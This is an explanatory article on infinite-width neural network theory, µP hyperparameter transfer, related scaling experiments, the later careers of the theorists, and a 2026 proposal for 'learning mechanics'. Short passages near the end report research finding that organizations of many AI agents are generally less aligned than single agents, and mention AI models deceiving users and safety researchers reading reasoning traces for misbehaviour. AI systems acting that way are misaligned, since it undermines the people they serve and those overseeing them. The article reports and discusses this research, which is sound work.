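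In February 2019 Yang, by then at Microsoft, proposed a general method that he later named Tensor Programs. He first used it to extend the Gaussian-process and kernel limits to other architectures and to make the signal-propagation results rigorous, according to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020).

A Tensor Program is a calculation on lists of $n$ numbers, one per neuron, that uses only three operations: multiplying a list by a random Gaussian matrix, applying a nonlinearity to each entry, and averaging over entries. A forward pass, a backward pass and a whole training run can all take this form. Yang proved that, as $n$ grows, the entries of each list behave like independent draws from one distribution, and he gave rules for computing each distribution from the earlier ones.

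The hard part is that the backward pass reuses the forward weights. Take an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ whose entries have variance $1/n$, start with a list of ones, and multiply first by the transpose of $A$ and then by $A$. If the two matrices were independent, the results would average zero. But entry $i$ contains the sum

$$\sum_j A_{ij}^2 \approx 1,$$

so the results average 1. The early papers could ignore this effect because they stopped at the first backward pass. After one training step the forward pass contains products of this kind, and the theory has to include them.

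By April 2019 Yang had realized that the method could describe training from start to finish. He spent the next year and a half rewriting its foundations in three papers before he and Edward Hu published the result. The resulting scaling rule, µP, therefore strictly depends on the Google Brain theory. Yang and Hu were also in personal contact with that group, and they thank Bahri, Lee, Schoenholz and Sohl-Dickstein for discussions and feedback.

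### A frozen kernel or feature learning

Yang and Hu looked for every sensible way to make a network infinitely wide. For a network of width $n$, they wrote the weights of layer $l$ as $W^l = n^{-a_l}w^l$, drew the entries of $w^l$ with variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and set the learning rate to $\eta n^{-c}$. Each choice of the exponents $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$ is a parametrization, a rule for how the initialization and learning rate change with width.

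Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial parametrization gives either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. A parametrization is unstable if signals grow without limit as the network gets wider, and trivial if training never changes the output.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why. Its output is $f = \sum_j v_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the output of hidden neuron $j$. Suppose that the initial output weights have size $n^{-q}$ and that training changes each $x_j$ by about $n^{-r}$. Gradient descent moves the neurons in directions that the output weights favour, so the products $v_j\,\Delta x_j$ mostly have the same sign. Together they change the output by about

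$$n \cdot n^{-q} \cdot n^{-r} = n^{1-q-r}.$$

The output stays finite only if $q + r$ is at least 1.

If $r$ is above zero, the change in each neuron vanishes at infinite width. Every neuron keeps its initial slope, so the straight-line approximation becomes exact and the network is a kernel method. The neural tangent kernel is the case $q = r = ½$. If $r$ is zero, the neurons change what they respond to, and $q$ must be at least 1. The initial output is then a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, each at most about $1/n$ in size, so it tends to zero. A feature-learning network of infinite width therefore initially outputs zero for every input, whereas a Gaussian process starts as a random function.

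| Parametrization | Change in the last hidden layer | Behaviour at infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate fixed | Grows with $n$ | Unstable |
| Standard, learning rate proportional to $1/n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | Kernel |
| Neural tangent | $n^{-1/2}$ | Kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | Order 1 | Feature learning |
| µP, any depth | Order 1 | Feature learning |

The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained by plain gradient descent for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. The nonlinearity is necessary because a linear network in which only the first layer trains has a fixed kernel even though its features change. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale the gradient of each weight before using it. With these optimizers the kernel regime takes a nonlinear form, but the choice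 is still between two regimes.

The theorem also rules out a limit that keeps a few more terms of the expansion in the weights than the kernel limit does. This is compatible with the textbook by Roberts and Yaida, whose extra terms are finite-width corrections that disappear in the limit.

Yang and Hu showed that training a network in the kernel regime on one task gives it no advantage in learning another. They demonstrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from ordinary text, and tested it on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". On one standard text collection, networks of width 256 and 1,024 answered 41.6% and 42.6% correctly, and the infinite-width µP limit reached 43.3%, while the kernel limit scored zero. This is a more serious failing than the modest loss of accuracy that kernels showed on CIFAR-10,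 because modern AI depends on learning from one body of data and then adapting to other tasks.

### Deriving µP for a small network

µP stands for maximal update parametrization. It makes every layer learn as fast as it can without signals growing with width. Take a network with one number as input, two hidden layers of $n$ neurons and one output, and train it with Adam. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient, which keeps the derivation short. The aim is that each hidden activation starts at order 1 and that a training step in any layer changes it by order 1 as well.

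A neuron in the first hidden layer has a single incoming weight. Both that weight and its changes can be of order 1 at any width.

A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up $n$ signals. At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows as $\sqrt n$ times the size of a weight. The initial weights should therefore have size $1/\sqrt n$. The changes during training don't cancel. Gradient descent changes the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in proportion to $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss at neuron $i$. When the same input comes again, the change in the sum is proportional to

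$$\sum_j \delta_i x_j \cdot x_j = \delta_i\sum_j x_j^2,$$

in which all $n$ terms have the same sign. Adam keeps those signs. Each change must therefore have size $1/n$, much smaller than the initial weight.

The output also sums $n$ signals, so its weights should change by $1/n$ too. Their initial size must be $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, because training soon aligns the hidden activations with these weights, as in the argument about $q$ and $r$.

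| Layer | Initial weight size | Adam learning rate | Going from width 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Hidden | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | Initial size ÷ 10, learning rate ÷ 100 |
| Output | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | Both ÷ 100 |

The entries show only how each quantity depends on width, and engineers still have to find the constant factors by experiment. With plain gradient descent, the weights should move by the same amounts, but the gradients depend on width, so the learning rates become $n$, 1 and $1/n$.

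Ordinary practice is to use one learning rate, say 0.001, for all layers. At width 100, a step changes the second hidden layer by about 0.1, which is reasonable. At width 10,000, it changes the layer by about 10, which ruins it. Dividing the learning rate by 100 fixes the hidden layer but makes the input layer learn a hundred times more slowly. In a language model, the input layer holds the numbers that represent each word, so a very wide model would hardly learn them.

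For transformers, µP also divides attention scores by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. Each score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of $d$ numbers. This sum grows as $\sqrt d$ when the lists are random, but training makes them correlated, so it grows as $d$.

### The GPT-3 experiment

*Tensor Programs V*, the 2022 paper with OpenAI, applied these rules. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if a network has a sensible infinite-width limit in which every layer learns, the best constants should approach fixed values as width grows. In one experiment with fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under standard rules shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, but under µP the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

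Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They made a proxy with about 40 million parameters by cutting the width to 256. They trained the proxy 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The full model was to be trained on 300 billion. About a hundred runs diverged. Among the rest, the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights mattered most, and the team left most other settings at their defaults. The search used about 7% as much computation as training the full model once.

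| | µP, 6.7 billion | Re-run with original settings, 6.7 billion | Published GPT-3, 6.7 billion | Published GPT-3, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict a passage's last word. Across the full set of tests, the µP model was comparable to the published model twice its size. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.03 to 1.98 would take about 1.4 times as many parameters.

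Any of three differences between the re-run and the µP model could account for part of the gain. The re-run was meant to use the same method of encoding word positions as the µP model, but the team discovered afterwards that it had used an older one. The µP model also followed a different learning-rate schedule, and the team trained it with 32-bit numbers because it diverged repeatedly at the usual 16-bit precision. The experiment is better evidence for the more modest claim that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well in a large one.

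A test on BERT, an older language model, avoids some of these problems. The team tried 256 combinations of hyperparameters on a proxy model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. BERT-large then reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version, and the search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When the team copied settings from the proxy under standard rules, training diverged.

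The theory covers only transfer across width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings also transfer fairly well across depth, batch size, text length and training time, as long as the proxy isn't too small (they suggest a width of at least 256). Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer, because the right amount depends on both the model's size and the amount of data.

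### Who adopted it

Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips, published some of the clearest figures. In 2023 it released Cerebras-GPT, language models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained several sizes with both standard rules and µP. The µP versions had 0.43% lower loss on average and 1.7% higher accuracy on other tasks. The gains were small, but the company also found that the µP models followed a scaling law more closely, which makes it easier to predict how the next larger model will perform.

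OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references but doesn't describe how the company tuned the model. The public evidence from xAI, which Yang helped found that year, is also indirect. xAI's released code for Grok-1 multiplies the numbers representing each word by about 78.4. Such multipliers are a normal part of µP, but this one is the square root of the model's width, 6,144, and transformers have used that factor since 2017. The code is compatible with µP but doesn't prove that xAI used it.

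Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a technique called MetaP. The company said that MetaP sets learning rates and initial weights for each layer, and that the chosen values transfer across batch size, width, depth and the number of training tokens. MetaP may be related to a 2022 paper by Sho Yaida, then at Meta, on a "meta-principled" family of scaling rules, but this is only a guess from the names, because the Llama 4 announcement gives no formulas for MetaP, cites no earlier research and doesn't mention Yaida. Yaida's family runs from neural tangent scaling to µP as a number $s$ goes from 0 to 1. He found that depth should grow in proportion to $n^{1-s}$, where $n$ is the width, for the network to keep learning features in a controlled way. At $s = 0$ this is the fixed ratio of depth to width in his textbook with Roberts.

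### Adding depth

Companies make models deeper as well as wider, but µP has no rule for depth. In a network with $L$ residual blocks, each block adds its output to a running total, which grows with $L$ unless the blocks contribute less. The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$.

The two main proposals are $\alpha = ½$ and $\alpha = 1$, and they differ because of the same distinction between random and coordinated sums used to derive µP. At the start the blocks are random, so $\alpha = ½$ is enough to keep the total finite. During training the blocks all change in ways that reduce the loss, so their changes add up. With 100 blocks and $\alpha = ½$, each block can change its output by only about 0.1 before the total changes by 1. This limit shrinks toward zero as depth grows, and each block becomes linear in its weights, much like a network in the kernel regime.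 With $\alpha = 1$, each block can change its output by about 1.

*Don't be lazy*, a 2025 paper from Cerebras and several universities, compares these rules in large transformers and recommends $\alpha = 1$ with matching rules for normalization layers and Adam, a combination it calls CompleteP. With CompleteP, learning rates transferred across both depth and width, and compute efficiency improved by 12% to 34% over the previous best rule. The theory assumes a fixed amount of training data, but its predictions also held when the researchers increased data along with model size, as companies do. The paper's co-authors include Boris Hanin, who worked with Roberts and Yaida on the research behind their textbook, and Joel Hestness, who led Baidu's early work on scaling laws.

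Simon and colleagues are less certain about depth. They note that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and think it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

### Whether transfer requires µP

Yang and colleagues argued that µP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. Under any other, the network either becomes a kernel method or has some layer stuck at its initial weights, where the learning rate has no meaning.

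Google researchers tested hyperparameter transfer in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), whose authors include Lee, Pennington, Sohl-Dickstein and Lechao Xiao from the old Google Brain group. They trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, using four parametrizations and three optimizers. Settings transferred under all four parametrizations once each layer had its own suitable learning rate. The standard parametrization with new per-layer learning rates outperformed µP.

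The disagreement is about an assumption in the derivation of µP, that all $n$ changes in a sum have the same sign. The paper calls this alignment, meaning that the weights line up with the data (this is unrelated to AI alignment). If the changes were completely unaligned, they would add up to only about $\sqrt n$ times the size of one change, and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$ would be safe. Going from width 100 to 10,000 would then mean dividing the rate by 10 instead of 100. The researchers measured alignment throughout training and concluded that the earlier theory may be too cautious. In many settings, its assumptions would have excluded the learning rates that worked best.

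This weakens the claim that µP is unique but supports its underlying approach. Both theories set each layer's learning rate according to how the layer's updates grow with width, and both predict worse results from using one learning rate for every layer.

### Why small models are such good guides

The theory does not fully explain why hyperparameter transfer works so well. Suppose that, at every learning rate, the losses of a small and a large model differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then using the small model's best learning rate, instead of the large model's own best, raises the large model's loss by at most $2\varepsilon$. For the two GPT-3 models, the gap in loss under the 2020 scaling law is about 1, so this argument allows an increase of up to about 2, which would make the copied settings useless.

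As models get wider, their best hyperparameters stabilize at a much smaller width than their loss does, which Yang and colleagues called a theoretical puzzle. A useful proxy has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but if its loss matched as well, nobody would need the large model.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) presents artificial problems in which the best settings converge as width grows, but tuning a small model still saves little or no computation. The infinite-width limit therefore doesn't explain by itself why transfer is useful. The researchers conjecture that in real training, a small number of directions in the space of weights determine the best learning rate and look much the same at every width, while the many remaining directions lower the loss in wider models but have little effect on the best rate.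 To look for this structure, they smoothed the path that the weights take during training and split its effect on the loss into the two parts. They found the structure in experiments with both plain gradient descent and Adam. It is sufficient for useful transfer but may not be necessary.

According to Simon and colleagues, this and two other recent attempts suggest that, under µP, a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings. One plausible candidate is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, because it also limits the learning rate in the catapult experiments. There is still no way to predict from the data and the architecture how small a proxy can be, so engineers find out by trying several widths.

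### DeepMind's networks without normalization

Researchers at DeepMind used signal propagation to change the architecture itself. Batch normalization keeps signals at a steady size, but it slows training and makes a model's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. In 2021 Andrew Brock, Soham De and Samuel Smith removed it from residual networks and kept the signals steady by calculation. Their blocks have the form

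$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \alpha\,F\!\left(\frac{x^l}{\beta^l}\right),$$

where $F$ is designed so that its output has variance 1 at the start. Each block then adds $\alpha^2$ to the variance of the total, and $\beta^l$ can be set in advance to the standard deviation that the theory predicts. With $\alpha = 0.2$, ten blocks raise the variance from 1 to 1.4. Inside $F$, ReLU reduces the variance of a standard Gaussian signal to about 0.34, as in the theory of batch normalization, and multiplying by $1/\sqrt{0.34}$, about 1.71, restores it.

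ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive, and random weights turn that average into a constant offset that differs from neuron to neuron. The researchers removed the offset by making each neuron's incoming weights sum to zero. Later that year, they and Karen Simonyan added a rule that shrinks any gradient too large relative to its weights. One of the resulting normalizer-free networks matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier, and trained up to 8.7 times faster. The largest reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet. DeepMind used a network of this type to process images in Flamingo, its 2022 model for images and text.

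Deep Kernel Shaping, also from 2021, went further and removed the residual connections. James Martens led the work, and Schoenholz and Sohl-Dickstein were among the co-authors. They extended the equations of Poole and colleagues to keep the correlation between two inputs from drifting to its fixed value. To do this, they shifted and rescaled each activation function so that the whole network changed correlations only mildly. In signal propagation notation, the product of $\chi$ over all layers should be about 1.5, or 1.004 per layer in a 100-layer network. Networks without residual connections or normalization then trained on ImageNet about as fast as ordinary residual networks, but only with K-FAC, a more complicated optimizer than most engineers use. They were also slightly less accurate on new images.

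Attention causes a further problem because each position in a text takes an average over other positions, so after many layers without residual connections all positions look the same. Bobby He, Martens and colleagues countered this in 2023 by starting each attention layer close to one that leaves every position unchanged. Deep transformers with residual connections but no normalization then trained as fast as standard ones. Transformers with neither needed about five times as many training steps.

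This result strongly supports the theory because it shows that the equations describe what residual connections and normalization do for training. It also explains why engineers kept both, since they add little computation and a simpler design without them takes five times as many training steps. Today's large language models still have both. The parts of this research still in use are mostly rules for setting initial weights, multipliers and learning rates. Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, although they count hyperparameter transfer as one of the exceptions.

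### Possible uses in alignment

Nearly all of this work makes models cheaper to train, or better for the same money, which helps careful and careless developers alike. Simon and colleagues list hyperparameter transfer among the practical benefits of theory, separately from the benefits for safety. In 2026 there was still disagreement about whether µP matters to safety at all.

µP could plausibly help alignment researchers measure how well their methods scale. They often try a method at several model sizes to see whether it will keep working, as Askell and colleagues did. If the learning rate suits the small models but not the large ones, a good method can seem to get worse with size. µP reduces that risk, but it does so for any study of how models change with size. Its value for alignment would depend on a case where better tuning reversed a conclusion about safety, and none of the µP papers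 described here includes one.

The rules are also weakest in fine-tuning, where much alignment training happens. Fine-tuning datasets are sometimes fairly small, so overfitting is a concern, and Yang and colleagues warn that their method may not be sufficient. They chose the fine-tuning settings for BERT by hand.

They also used the method in reverse, going from large models to small ones. When a language model with 6 billion parameters in another project kept breaking down in the middle of training, the team converted its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the breakdown there and fixed it by retuning the small model. They also reproduced the failure of a transformer of width 8,192 at width 256 and traced it to attention scores that grew out of control. This is closer to the work of safety researchers, who would also like to study the failures of large models in small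 ones. But the failures the team reproduced came from training settings, which the theory can translate between sizes. Deceiving a user takes abilities that a small model may lack at any learning rate.

Yang and Hu's theorem may matter more to alignment theorists than the tuning method does. It implies that a theory of what a pretrained model has learned needs the feature-learning limit, which is extremely hard to calculate for deep networks. Even with a simple polynomial nonlinearity, the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of training steps, and for Word2Vec Yang and Hu had to use a linear network with one hidden layer. Engineers can use µP without these calculations because it only requires knowing how large each update should be, but an alignment researcher would need to know what the model learns from the updates.

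## Where the teams and their members went, 2020 to 2026

Many of the people who had built wide-network theory turned to other work while engineers were learning to use µP. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a company could gain from one very large model, and the theorists' employers reorganized around such models. Kaplan and McCandlish left OpenAI early in this period to help found Anthropic. Others changed employers later, or kept their jobs and changed subject.

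| Researcher | Around 2020 | Later position | Kind of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Dyer, Guy Gur-Ari, Aitor Lewkowycz | Google | Google, 2022 | Capabilities |
| Jaehoon Lee | Google Brain | Google DeepMind, then Anthropic from June 2024 | Science of training at Google; unspecified at Anthropic |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Google Brain | Anthropic, by August 2025 | Includes safety |
| Yasaman Bahri | Google Brain | Google DeepMind | Theory |
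| Daniel Roberts | Diffeo, then Salesforce | OpenAI, from 2024 | Capabilities |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | xAI, from 2023 | Capabilities, with theory as a means |
| Sho Yaida | Facebook | Meta | Theory for training |
| Andrey Gromov | Academic physics | Meta | Experiments on large models; theory |

"Capabilities" here means work on what models can do, as opposed to whether they do what people intend.

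### Google's turn to reasoning

In 2019 Dyer and Gur-Ari used Feynman diagrams to count powers of $1/n$, and in 2020 they helped Lewkowycz and Bahri explain the catapult effect. By 2022 Dyer, Gur-Ari and Lewkowycz were training language models to solve mathematical problems. Dyer and Gur-Ari, then members of a Google team named Blueshift, announced the resulting model, Minerva.

Minerva learned first from general text and then from technical text. Neyshabur, a computer scientist who worked on it, lists the results on his Google page. Minerva correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate-level problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences, without a calculator or other tools. It did better when it wrote many solutions to the same problem and the researchers took the most common answer. If a model gets the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts and no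 single wrong answer appears more than 10 times, the most common answer is correct even though most attempts are wrong. With this method, the largest version solved about half of a standard set of competition problems. The best earlier published result on that set was about 7%.

Some of the same researchers tested whether a transformer trained on short problems could solve longer ones. Ordinary fine-tuning worked badly at every model size. Models did much better when the prompt showed them how to write out each step before answering. Safety researchers later came to value such written steps because they can read them for signs of misbehaviour. Both projects depended on large models, suitable text and well-chosen prompts, and neither needed wide-network theory.

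In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The remaining Brain theorists were now in the same organization as DeepMind's alignment researchers, but the merged laboratory's main project was Gemini, a family of large models, and theorists went to work on it. Lee spent his last period at Google on Gemini and on a team called Path to AGI, concentrating on the science of pretraining.

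Adam Brown, another physicist, now leads Blueshift. According to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*, the team works on "advancing the scientific and reasoning capabilities of artificial intelligence", and Brown is a core contributor to Gemini. He joined Google in 2018 after posts at Princeton and Stanford, where he studied topics including black holes, the multiverse and space elevators. Blueshift's stated focus has shifted from why training works to what models can do.

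### Lee and Sohl-Dickstein at Anthropic

Lee had moved from infinite-width networks to research on how to build language models well before he changed employer. In 2023 he and Justin Gilmer, the former Brain resident who had studied adversarial examples, helped supervise a study that reproduced the training failures of large transformers in small ones. In 2024 he helped write a paper on training language models on compressed text, along with Jeffrey Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein, his colleagues from the infinite-width papers.

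Lee joined Anthropic in June 2024. He describes his work there only as research in machine learning and artificial intelligence. That could mean safety, capabilities or both, since Anthropic is known for safety but also trains some of the most capable models in the world.

There is better evidence about Sohl-Dickstein. In his August 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, given for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he mentioned a safety paper in progress that measured organizations of many AI agents (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025). He and his colleagues were finding that these organizations were more capable than single agents and generally less aligned. He later studied the kinds of errors that AI models make as they become more capable.

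Most of the talk was about how to choose a research project when AI may soon do much of the work. Sohl-Dickstein expected that within roughly two to five years, machines would be able to do the intellectual tasks that researchers do. A scientist could therefore spend two hard years on a problem that a model could by then solve about as well in three days. He advised working in fairly large groups on targeted projects, and admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration, an effect he found "horrifying" but probably unavoidable.

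He then gave the questions he uses himself: how much good the project would do if it worked perfectly, whether it will still matter when it is finished, whether more computing power will make the result more useful or replace it, and how many other people are already doing it. He said that an idea everyone thinks is good is a bad choice, because ten other groups are probably working on it.

His list of promising directions included safety, which he called a small field that still lacks a settled way of classifying risks. It also included using AI for science, advising governments, forecasting capabilities and studying finished models scientifically. For the last of these, he kept a place for statistical physics, alongside methods from neuroscience, psychology and economics.

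This is one person's advice, and he didn't present it as the reason he left Google. But it fits his own change of subject, because a theory of random networks would score poorly on several of his questions if AI could soon derive it without help.

### From theory to experiments on large models

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024), which Roberts co-wrote, shows a similar change of method. The team wanted to know how many layers they could delete from a finished language model before it stopped working.

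In a transformer with residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running total $x$. If a block of $k$ layers hardly changes the direction of that total, the model may be able to do without it. To find such blocks, the researchers measured the angle between the total before the block and the total after it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{l}\cdot x^{l+k}}{|x^{l}|\,|x^{l+k}|}\right).$$

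The distance $d$ is 0 if the direction stays the same and ½ if it turns through a right angle. The team averaged $d$ over many passages of text and cut out the block with the smallest average. They then joined the remaining parts and briefly trained the shortened model to repair the damage.

Models from Meta's Llama 2 family kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions until the team had removed roughly half of their layers, and then accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Models from the Qwen family failed once about a fifth of their layers were gone. The loss on ordinary text, however, rose smoothly as the team removed more layers and repaired the model each time, so the loss curve didn't show where the model stopped being able to answer questions. This is a small example of the problem with using loss to forecast abilities.

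Gromov and colleagues suggested that either training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallower layers hold most of the knowledge needed for the tests. The tests mostly measured knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a model can solve long problems with half its layers missing.

The method resembles physics in tracking one aggregate quantity instead of billions of weights, but the team found by experiment, not calculation, that half the layers were dispensable. They cited cheaper models as the practical benefit. Interpretability researchers might also want to know where a model stores its knowledge, though the team didn't design the study for them.

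Both physicists kept some connection with theory. Gromov had published an analytic solution for a network that learns modular arithmetic. In 2026 he co-wrote a study of the origin of scaling laws. Simon and colleagues cite it for the possibility that the exponents in these laws depend on the architecture and optimizer as well as the data. The 2023 work on transformers by Yaida, also at Meta, had stayed closer to the textbook.

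Roberts joined OpenAI in 2024, after a fellowship at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. According to the introduction to Sequoia's interview with him, *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he became a core contributor to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. His work on o1 was capabilities work, and in 2025 he spoke publicly about putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for o1.

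When interviewers asked Roberts whether so many physicists work on AI because of talent or herd behaviour, he said it was both. Physicists who left universities used to go into finance, later into data science, and then into machine learning. He thought machine learning also suits them because experiments are quick and the mathematics is familiar. He mentioned a half-serious argument among theoretical physicists that if AI will soon answer their questions anyway, the fastest way to get the answers is to work on AI.

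Roberts chose OpenAI because he expected progress to need new ideas as well as larger models. A Sequoia partner had compared the company to the Manhattan Project, as the place where physicists now wanted to be, and Roberts agreed that the two were alike in scale and ambition. He still believed that researchers can understand large models the way physicists understand gases, a position he called contrarian. These are the views of one physicist about to start a new job, but they suggest that a theorist could move to capabilities work without giving up on theory.

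When Yang helped found xAI in July 2023, he wrote that a "theory of everything" for large neural networks would be central to taking AI to the next level. He wanted theory to produce stronger models, as µP had already done on a modest scale. In January 2026 he announced that he was stepping back to an advisory role.

### How a linear network learns one thing at a time

Bahri, a member of the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, continued to publish theory. In 2025 she co-wrote two papers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each word. One of them, written with Jamie Simon of Imbue, gave a mathematical solution for the training of a model very similar to Word2Vec, from start to finish. The solution shows which features the model learns and when, so it was progress on the problem that Yang and Hu had faced.

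A network with two weights in a row shows the mechanism. Its output is $f = abx$, and training should make the product $u = ab$ equal to a target $s$. Suppose the input is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the two weights start out equal and small. Gradient descent with tiny steps then gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

The growth rate is proportional to $u$ itself, so very little happens at first and then $u$ rises quickly. It reaches half of its final value at

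$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right),$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. If $u_0 = 0.001$, a target of 3 is half learned at about $t = 1.3$ and a target of 1 at about $t = 3.5$. When the stronger one is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 1% of its final size.

With suitable inputs and initial weights, a deep linear network's learning of each independent pattern in the data follows an equation of this kind, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones. In the kernel limit, by contrast, the errors begin to shrink immediately and the features never change. Like the deep linear network, the word-embedding model learned one direction after another. When the researchers trained it on Wikipedia, each leading direction corresponded to a recognizable topic.

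That result is closer to what interpretability researchers need than most earlier theory. These researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction inside a model, and the calculation shows such directions forming. But the calculation is for a model far simpler than a transformer, and nobody has extended the full solution to transformers.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon gathered a group of young theorists at a retreat in the Berkshires, and in April 2026 fourteen researchers published the resulting paper, "There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning". Imbue, a company that builds open tools for AI agents, paid for the retreat and funds Simon as a research fellow. He is the only author who lists Imbue as an affiliation. The authors named the theory they foresee "learning mechanics" because it would describe how a model's weights move during training.

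They offered five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Some simplified networks are exactly solvable, as in the example above. Limits such as infinite width reveal how larger systems behave. A few empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe complicated models well. Theorists can separate the effects of many hyperparameters, with µP as the best example. Different models often develop similar behaviour and internal representations.

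One of the empirical laws is that, when a network trains on all its data at every step, the curvature of the loss in the steepest direction usually rises to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it levels off near 200. The catapult effect begins at the same threshold, and here too the growing oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, which stops the rise. Researchers have since shown that, for several optimizers, training follows smooth gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature.

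Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also seem to represent the world in more similar ways as they improve. If such similarities are widespread, a theory or safety tool developed on one model should be easier to apply to another. But the evidence is hard to interpret because it depends on how researchers measure similarity. Simon's co-author Daniel Kunin warned on Imbue's podcast that very different objects can look alike in high dimensions.

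The paper also names an assumption behind much of the field, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere on a grid. On this view, finite size saves money but generally makes the model worse. According to the paper, a general benefit of finite size that nobody can get any other way would refute the hypothesis. Feature learning alone does not refute it, because networks using µP still learn features at infinite width.

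### Regulation, oversight and interpretability

In their case for safety, Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and that a technology is hard to regulate without a clear description of it. In the podcast, Simon said that people currently describe models by raw totals, such as the number of training tokens or operations. A theory might supply more meaningful quantities. He also argued that humans will need some independent understanding of AI systems unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves.

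Simon said he was never quite sure how central to make this motive. Imbue gave another reason for its funding, the hope that a theory will make deep learning systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize". That would help with concerns about a few companies holding too much power, but making models easier to build could also help dangerous ones spread.

The most specific proposal for safety is a partnership with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a trained model reaches its answers. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Physics would not tell anyone what a given circuit means. It could test the assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as these:

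- a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity;
- a feature or circuit sits in particular parts of the model;
- each feature matters for only a small share of inputs;
- complicated mechanisms are combinations of simpler ones.

A theory of training might show when each assumption holds and when it fails. It might also explain how a mechanism forms, which is hard to see in a finished model.

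Interpretability would also help theorists. Interpretability researchers had found that small networks solve modular arithmetic by turning numbers into waves. This gave theorists a definite fact to explain, and Kunin, Simon and others derived why training produces those waves. According to Kunin, theorists could also learn from interpretability to pay more attention to data, because they have tended to choose problems that suit their favourite mathematics and leave the data until last.

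So far the partnership is mostly a plan. The modular arithmetic result shows that it can work for a small network whose correct features are already known, but safety researchers usually work with large models whose features are unknown.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Soon after the paper appeared, a member of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, reviewed it in *Quick Paper Review*. The reviewer liked the paper and recommended that interpretability researchers at least skim it, but thought it made a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics had mostly explained things people already knew. The reviewer considered µP an exception, but thought engineers could also find its rules by experiment or from a simple model.

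The most important objection for alignment is that the theory describes averages over many weights and examples, so it does not aim to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned. The reviewer concluded that it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing a model. Simon and colleagues could accept most of this, since they leave questions of meaning to interpretability research. Any benefit to auditing would still have to come through methods developed by others.

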